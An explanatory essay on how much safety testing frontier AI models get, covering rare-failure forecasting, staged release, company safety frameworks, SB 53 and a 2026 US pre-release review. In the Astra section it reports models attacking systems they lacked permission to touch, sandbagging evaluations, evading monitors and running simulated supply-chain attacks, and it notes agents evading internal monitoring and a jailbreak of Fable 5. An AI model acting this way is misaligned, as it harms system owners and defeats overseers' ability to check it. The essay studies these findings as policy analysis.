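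Finally, the calculation covers only harm to users, but a model can also harm people who never use it. If criminals use the chatbot to attack hospitals, anyone could be a victim. Applying the one-in-a-million cap to all 8 billion people would allow 8,000 harms a year and require only about 20 million test sessions. The number of users would matter again, because more users would mean more sessions that could harm the same 8 billion people. The cap is very lenient when the risk is spread over everyone, so a regulator would probably also want to limit total harm.

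### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Since nobody can run quadrillions of tests, researchers have looked for ways to learn about rare behaviour from fewer. One approach, used by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, is to study near misses. A model can give many answers to the same question, so even if 1,000 test questions all get harmless answers, one of them might still produce a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and another only once in a million. Most of the danger after release comes from the few questions most likely to produce a harmful answer.

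These highest probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of questions grows. Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The expected highest score in a set of questions rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of questions users will ask.

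Misuse forecasts that used 900 questions to predict the risk from 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Underestimating the risk gives developers false confidence, and in a broader set of comparisons the method did so 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

A tenfold error is small compared with the millionfold range of risk tolerances, though it is large by most standards. The length of the extrapolation is a more serious limitation. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to about 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested, whereas going from 1.3 million conversations to 52 billion is a 40,000-fold increase. They expect the method to work at larger scales but didn't test it there. The method also assumes that people will keep asking the same kinds of questions and that attackers won't adapt.

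Other methods make the rare behaviour more common, then correct for the change. Angell and colleagues altered models to make them less safe, collected harmful answers, and calculated how likely the original model was to give each one. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside evaluators with only black-box access couldn't use it. Kim and colleagues concentrated their tests on the inputs that caused most failures, and in the best case needed 156 times fewer samples. If that gain carried over to the chatbot, it would need about 10 million test sessions instead of 1.6 billion. But they used fill-in-the-blank maths problems, where they knew every possible input, and real conversations are much more varied.

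*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) presents a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviors without access to the model's internals. The method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one prompt in ten produces a fairly long answer, one in ten of those produces a very long one, and one in ten of those an extremely long one, the probability of an extremely long answer is 1 in 1,000. The method needed as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produced wastefully long answers. The estimate depends on the mix of artificial prompts used, and the paper warns against reading it as the rate in real use.

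The field is still immature. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of training a model to produce realistic examples of a rare behaviour. None of the earlier methods beat running the original model until the behaviour appears and then training on those examples. This simple approach works only if the behaviour is common enough to find.

### Staged release

A company can also gather evidence by releasing a model to a small group first. The questions then come from real use and give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. Jones and colleagues suggest using small trial releases to collect realistic questions, then monitoring the riskiest ones after the full release to forecast how much longer the release can safely continue.

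Suppose the chatbot's true rate of serious harm is 1 in 10 million sessions, about 50 times the limit. If the company releases it to 1 million people for four weeks, they will run 40 million sessions and suffer about four serious harms. The chance of at least one is 98%, so the company will probably find out that something is wrong. If it releases the chatbot to all 100 million people at once, about 400 of them will be seriously harmed in the same four weeks.

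How fast to expand is also a choice about how much risk to accept, and the rule of three gives a rough guide. After *n* sessions without a harm, the next *m* sessions could plausibly cause up to 3*m*/*n* harms. If each stage has ten times as many sessions as all earlier stages combined, each could plausibly cause up to 30 harms. If each stage has only as many sessions as all earlier stages combined, the limit falls to 3, but reaching full release takes much longer.

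This only works if the company notices the harms quickly. Someone who takes bad medical advice may not fall ill for months, and may never connect the illness with the chatbot. The first users also take a risk on behalf of everyone else. That seems acceptable if they know about it and chose to take part, but people who never use the chatbot haven't agreed to the risk.

Early users may also be unrepresentative. A company that first releases a model to customers it has vetted will learn little about how criminals would use it. Restricting access does reduce the danger in the meantime, and Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying the expected harm by a number that depends on the type of release. The number is 1 for public access through the company's own servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and potentially more than 1 for a model that anyone can download. Staged release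 works poorly for downloadable models because the company can't take back the copies if a later stage goes wrong.

Staged release is most useful for harms that are individually small and fairly frequent. Nobody should wait for an event that could kill 1,000 people to happen in order to learn how likely it is. A small release might still reveal warning signs, such as users getting partial help with a weapon, but the company would have to decide in advance which signs should stop the rollout. It would also have to decide when to move to the next stage, and if a competitor is close behind, the company will have the same reason to hurry as it had before the first release.

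## Developers set the amount: company safety frameworks and California's SB 53

Frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks that explain how they decide on testing, including which dangers they test for and what they do with the results. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first framework that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one by 2025. The frameworks began as voluntary promises. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its framework, but the developer still decides what to promise.

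### Three companies' frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) all use capability thresholds, but for somewhat different dangers.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment |
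| When the company assesses a model | Every three to six months, and when it releases a significantly more capable model | Before it releases a frontier model | Before the first outside release, and again after a big enough change |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum |

At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the staff's risk report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the board, what they decided. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies' models already pose.

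OpenAI's framework has two levels of dangerous ability. A "High" model could make an existing route to severe harm easier, so it needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could create a new route, so it also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can reject. The board can reverse the leaders' decision.

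Google sets "alert thresholds" below its danger levels to get a warning before a model becomes dangerous. For later versions of a model, staff first check whether abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier case for release. If not, Google can skip the full assessment. It can also skip the assessment when giving a model to a few trusted testers. For misuse risks such as cyberattacks, Google requires deployment safeguards only for outside releases, so this part of the framework does little to address METR's concern that a model can be dangerous before its release.

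Google names the Launch Review forum in its 2026 responsibility report, but the framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function". The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the update overall but calls its new governance section thin, and notes that Google still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

None of these companies commits to a number of trials or weeks of testing. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Google aims to give models suitable tools and computing power during tests, because attackers may try much harder than its testers do. In AI research, however, Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does, so it also looks at how much AI has sped up its own work.

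A developer can test for a danger without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic, for example, tests hacking ability for its system cards, but its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the policy doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards, whatever the results.

### How the promises have changed

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, was more specific about depth. For example, it called for using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities and leaving a sixfold safety buffer below the danger level. In October 2024, the company replaced these numbers with a general requirement to match the effort that a real adversary would make. It also relaxed the schedule for full assessments from every three months of improvements to every six, or sooner if effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold.

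The company had a sensible reason for the second change. It had found that the three-month schedule led staff to run frequent tests when they could have been running more thorough ones and improving their methods. But a company that wanted to spend less on testing could give the same reason, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if only the careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a clear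 lead with a highly capable model and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors can make such a case, it also promises to delay until its safeguards match theirs. In the most likely situation, a close race in which some competitors are careless, it makes no firm promise to stop, though it says it would strongly consider it.

Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since then. The threshold is now met if AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be much slower without AI tools. The company said it wanted to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which had been hard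 to define. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if a model has crossed this threshold and the public version of the report omits important information, or if the Trust asks for a review. By making the threshold harder to cross, Anthropic also made an automatic review less likely.

OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). It planned to address it through its terms of use and by monitoring how people used its models. Google still has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it calls exploratory. Two companies with similar expertise therefore reached different conclusions about whether manipulation belongs in a safety framework.

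OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the new version as more focused, with stronger requirements for reducing risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, agrees that the new version is clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it calls the framework a weak commitment because it doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

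Some changes have tightened the rules. Google's 2026 version added a lower tier of dangers to track and stricter security against insiders and well-resourced criminals. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Trust the power to demand an outside review. Anthropic also publishes a list of changes with each new version, which lets outsiders follow changes to its testing schedule.

### How researchers scored the frameworks

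In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates companies' risk management, compared twelve frameworks with established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They drew up 65 weighted criteria covering how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. They scored every company on every criterion and gave a quotation and a reason for each score.

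Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a lot without developing new practices.

The researchers scored written commitments, so a low score doesn't mean that a company tests badly. A company would score poorly if it tested thoroughly but promised little, and could score well even if it broke its promises. The researchers also looked more at whether a commitment existed than at how good it was, and some of the scoring was subjective. The standard came from earlier work at SaferAI, and other experts might have weighted the criteria differently. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they scored.

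Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that weren't already on their lists. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven companies scored 0% on internal audit.

Consulting the public or a regulator about an unstated limit would be hard. In its policy, Anthropic promises to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks, but the public has no part in the decision. Google says it may involve governments and other outsiders "where appropriate". By contrast, the US nuclear regulator held public meetings and asked for comments before it adopted its safety goals, and operators couldn't choose their own.

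### GPT-6 Astra

The release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first test of how the company would treat a Critical model. On August 7, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical hacking ability in the then-unreleased model and was slowing its development.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. A security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had contributed to the slowdown. OpenAI now monitored all of Astra's work with software tools and expected staff to pause a suspicious activity if they couldn't rule out a serious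 breach within 30 minutes. Monitoring required about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered.

On September 1, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, a rating it had never given a model before. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework didn't specify what safeguards a Critical model would need, only that the company should halt further development until it had specified them. OpenAI therefore had to work out the safeguards when it already had a Critical model.

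OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated September 3, 19 working days after the first warning. The tests covered medical advice, false statements, deception of users, respect for restrictions and attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. OpenAI also replayed its own staff's coding sessions to predict how the model would misbehave, using the simulation method from the previous section. Two outside organisations tested whether Astra behaved as intended: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deceptive behaviour. UK AISI also examined how well people could monitor the model.

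Some of the results were reassuring. OpenAI had built a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would attack systems it had no permission to touch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and that Astra never did. A zero is more reassuring when it comes from more runs, but by the rule of three, even 300 runs without an attack would be compatible with a true rate of 1%.

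OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, because it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being caught. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when asked to carry out sabotage. The testers had asked for this behaviour, so it isn't evidence that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary tests. But it makes a low score on a dangerous task weaker evidence of safety than it used to be, and repeating the test wouldn't fix that.

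OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which required significant computing power. It released the model first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying users over the following days. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities.

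Almost four weeks after the system card, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra had created fake identities and slipped malicious code into simulated open-source projects during government tests. The tests touched no real systems. OpenAI's score of zero and UK AISI's 29.2% come from different situations, so they don't contradict each other, but they show how much a model's apparent safety can depend on who designs the test.

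OpenAI behaved better with Astra than Boeing did with the 737 MAX. Boeing classified an MCAS failure two levels below catastrophic, which saved it work, whereas OpenAI gave Astra the highest danger rating and accepted the delays and extra costs that followed. Still, OpenAI defined the rating, chose most of the tests and decided that the new safeguards were good enough. A less careful company could have followed the same steps and given Astra a lower rating.

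### Commercial pressure

The best-known evidence that competition shortens testing is an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. The article, based on interviews with people familiar with the process, reported that staff and outside groups had days to test new models, down from months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. Testers had had six months with GPT-4, and one of them said that some dangerous abilities had come to light only after two months. Some tests also used earlier versions of a model than the one released to the public.

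OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It said the versions it tested were essentially the same as those it released.

This reply is partly convincing. Automated tests can do in a day what used to take people weeks, so a shorter test can be just as thorough. But automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to look for. The GPT-4 tester's experience suggests that people need time to explore before they can make some discoveries, and Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests. The people who spoke to the newspaper were mostly anonymous and may have been unusually worried, but OpenAI explained the change in testing times they described and didn't deny it.

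Competition has also affected the frameworks. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) described a new clause that lets OpenAI change its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Google may also consider other companies' models, reasoning that its own release probably adds little risk if a similar model with few safeguards is already public.

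That reasoning is correct for any single release, because a terrorist who can already get help from one model gains little from a second. But if every company reasons this way, a second company can cite a careless one to justify a slightly weaker standard, and the two together make it easier for a third to follow. Each can truthfully say that it added little risk, even if the total has become very high. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. If the company uses this argument when overall risk is high, it has to publish an analysis of its competitors and explain what it did to warn the public.

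Developers sometimes slow down despite competition. The Astra slowdown was expensive, and Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* on September 29 that OpenAI had held back its next model, GPT-6.1. Concern about security may be partly commercial, since a company could lose customers if its model attacked someone. This pressure works better for harms that people would quickly trace to the company than for slow or hidden ones.

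### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, passed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have annual revenue of more than $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, the same compute threshold as in the revoked federal order.

Such a company must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, what thresholds it uses and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and of how much outside evaluators were involved. It must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally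 within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic dangers.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum amount of testing. A company could promise a week of tests in its safety framework and comply by doing just that. If it wants to do less, it can change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Drug and aircraft manufacturers, by contrast, have to meet a regulator's standard.

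A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a company promises to test "as appropriate", a court would struggle to find that it had tested too little. This gives companies a reason to make vague promises. The fine is also small for companies of this size. The invented chatbot company in the previous section would have spent $156 million on tests, so a $1 million fine alone wouldn't persuade it to run them, though bad publicity might.

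Companies' voluntary frameworks and their legal ones are sometimes separate documents. Anthropic says its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in a plainer sense than the law does, and it addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law. A company might therefore be able to drop a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy without breaking California law.

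The most detailed review so far is *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California lets companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose what they do so that officials can check it and write better laws later.

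The report supports this approach but argues that California has a lot left to do. The state needs more people and organisations that can evaluate models, and it must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. It also has to settle which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Without capable evaluators and good incident reports, the state can't verify much and has to trust the companies. New York and Illinois have passed or adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's version could spread.

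Several contributors have since joined organisations with a stake in the outcome. One writer now works at Anthropic, another works at the California office that receives the incident reports, and one adviser works at OpenAI. This shows how small the pool of experts is, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have started letting outsiders work inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

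OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works on an agreed set of questions and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication. A delayed report on a model's dangers is much less useful if it comes out after the company has replaced the model.

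In an earlier project with this kind of access, two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring, and gaps in the company's monitoring of its reinforcement learning runs. Someone who could only send questions to a finished model would probably have missed these problems. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as Astra.

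The comparison with bank examiners is only partly right. Bank examiners have legal authority, so a bank can't send them away for being too critical, whereas METR is inside Anthropic and OpenAI because the companies agreed to it. An evaluator who expects to need access again next year may soften a criticism without being asked. Anthropic recognises this danger in its rules for reviewing risk reports, where it says that reviewers shouldn't depend entirely on it and similar companies for their revenue, reputation and success.

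Embedded evaluators also don't decide whether to release a model. They can tell the public that a company tested too little, which constrains a company that cares about its reputation. But the company still decides how much testing to do and what result is good enough.

### Should developers decide?

Developers know their models far better than anyone else. OpenAI could simulate Astra's behaviour by replaying its own staff's coding sessions, and its new monitoring starts by reading the model's internal activity. A regulator would need years to build the same data and tools. The FAA relied on Boeing's engineers for a similar reason, but their expertise didn't help the FAA when Boeing withheld important results. Developers' knowledge is a good reason to have them design and run many of the tests, as long as someone else can see the results. It is a weaker reason to let them decide how much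 risk the public should bear, because knowledge of how a model works can't determine how many deaths are acceptable.

Speed is a stronger argument for letting developers set the amount of testing. Anthropic replaced its fixed tests partly because its most accurate ones changed so often that the board couldn't practically approve them in advance. OpenAI paused training within weeks of discovering a problem, while the FAA took more than four years longer than Europe to adopt a rule about hidden aircraft failures. A law that specified particular tests for AI would probably be out of date before it took effect. But a regulator could set the acceptable level of risk and let developers keep updating the tests, since that level wouldn't have to change every time someone invented a better hacking test.

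Developers can also protect dangerous information and trade secrets more easily if fewer people have access to their models. This matters most for weapons tests, where a leak could cause the harm the tests are supposed to prevent. The embedded evaluators show that developers can manage this risk, at least when they give access to only a few trusted people.

The most serious objection is that developers have a conflict of interest. In the earlier example, a company that expected to pay for only 1% of the harm it caused would do a tenth of the testing that was best for society. Developers can reply that their staff care about safety and that a disaster could destroy the company. Both are probably true, and the Astra slowdown supports them. But a company can't lose more than everything it has, so it has little extra reason to guard against an accident ten times as bad as one that would bankrupt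 it.

Competition makes this worse, because a company that wants to test more may fear falling behind one that tests less. Anthropic gives this as its main reason for dropping its unconditional promise to pause. It may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, but that would be a reason for rules that bind all the companies at once. Anthropic accepts this conclusion, and writes in its policy that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which of those arguments are good enough.

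Companies can also rewrite their rules, and they are most tempted to do so when a rule is about to constrain them. Regulators change their rules too, as the FDA did with its one-trial policy, and in a field this young some changes are improvements. But the FDA published a draft and had to take comments on it, whereas Anthropic's leaders propose changes to its policy and its own board approves them. SB 53 makes companies explain changes to the frameworks it requires, but only afterwards. A notice period before a weaker rule took effect would be a small burden on an honest company, and would let employees, outside evaluators and the state object while the old rule still applied.

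## The US government's pre-release review of 2026

California requires frontier developers to disclose how they test their models but doesn't test the models itself. In 2026, federal officials began reviewing the most capable models before release. In June, they forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. The review is officially voluntary, and the government hasn't published the standard a model has to meet.

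### Testing by agreement

The Commerce Department tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes agreements that gave NIST access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. The agreements left out some frontier companies and didn't provide for telling the public about the tests. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the department announced earlier in 2026 that it had signed agreements with frontier developers for CAISI to test models before release.

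These agreements partly settled who runs the tests. They were voluntary, so a developer that disagreed with CAISI's findings could still release its model.

Some officials wanted more than this after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, which seemed able to find security flaws in much of the world's software. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them. The White House then drafted an executive order.

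### What Executive Order 14409 provides

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2. It is mostly about protecting the government's own computers, but Section 3 deals with frontier models.

It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' skill at hacking and other cyber tasks, and to choose a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides whether a model is over the threshold and therefore a "covered frontier model". This trigger fits the danger better than a compute threshold, because a model that hacks well counts however little computation went into it. But developers can't run a classified test themselves, so they have to ask the government whether their model is covered.

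A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, so offering only a week would still comply with the order. The order does not specify which tests officials should run.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Many news reports instead describe the period as ending with the model's public release. The trusted partners might include companies that run critical infrastructure and want to fix their security flaws before criminals find them. The order doesn't limit how long these partners can have the model before everyone else does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

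The order also doesn't specify what result is good enough. It expressly doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and it gives developers no rights they could enforce in court. But the disclaimer covers only Section 3. Agencies kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

### How 90 days became 30

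The draft that Trump was due to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days but was otherwise almost identical to the final order, including the disclaimer about licensing. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the draft in full.

The White House cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned the president that morning. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that he was concerned a voluntary review could turn into licensing in practice, slow American companies and let China take the lead. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order, while OpenAI supported it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had instead urged Trump to make testing mandatory.

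WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* says that Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross revived the plan. AI companies had complained that 90 days was too burdensome, but executives at several of the largest told the White House that it couldn't put off an order forever. *Trump signs narrower executive order on AI oversight after industry objections* (2026) reports that industry insiders had pushed for closer to two weeks. Trump signed once he felt enough of the industry would accept 30 days.

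Sacks welcomed the 30-day review period. In a post quoted in MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026), he wrote that companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

The reported debate was about how much delay companies would accept. None of these accounts mentions testers telling the White House how long they needed. Drug companies also had a say in E1's figure of 1,500 patients, but the regulators published a draft for comment and explained which harms a trial of that size would miss.

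### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

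At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received an export control order to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the US and its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify some software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this wasn't dangerous, since several less capable models could find the same flaws and every model Anthropic tested could write the same code.

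Officials had another reason. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an Axios report in which an official said the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until national security agencies had strengthened their own defences. This position is coherent, since a model that finds security flaws is less dangerous once people have fixed them. But Anthropic couldn't have met this condition by testing Fable for longer, because the condition depended on how secure the government's computers were.

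*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on June 26. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and customers got Fable back on July 1. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

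The new filter also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* mentions users who complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks.

The withdrawal of Fable was probably a false alarm, at least as a response to the Amazon report. Most of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger, and the government hasn't published its account. Still, officials let the model return after a fairly narrow fix, and if other models could already do the same things, withdrawing Fable did little to stop anyone from doing them.

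Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law with a clear and transparent process. It has also proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first criterion, because existing models could do the same. A shared scale would have made the dispute between the two sides more specific. But Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, so if officials adopted it, AI companies would have largely written the rules for recalling their own products.

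### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were still offline. Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by The Decoder that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis".

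The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI complied but argued, in a statement quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. The government cleared a broad launch on about July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

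OpenAI called its participation voluntary (Fortune, 2026). The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* disagrees, arguing that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier implicitly threatened every other developer. OpenAI had reportedly supported the executive order in May, so it might have agreed without a threat. But it wasn't in a good position to refuse just after Anthropic had lost its best product overnight.

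Even without the threat, the government took on much more of the decision here than under the CAISI agreements. It chose when the public could get the model and which companies could get it first. It didn't publish its reasons for restricting GPT-5.6 or clearing it.

### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials until August 1 to design the voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on August 3 that they had finished. The next day, officials discussed the framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it.

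Some details of the framework have leaked. It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A person familiar with the White House briefing told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". A group of officials from different parts of the government runs the review, rather than a single agency.

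The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a strange gap in a security review, because developers can't recall these models after release. Some of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which might not have volunteered them for review anyway. American developers of open models worry that customers will prefer closed models if those appear to have the government's approval.

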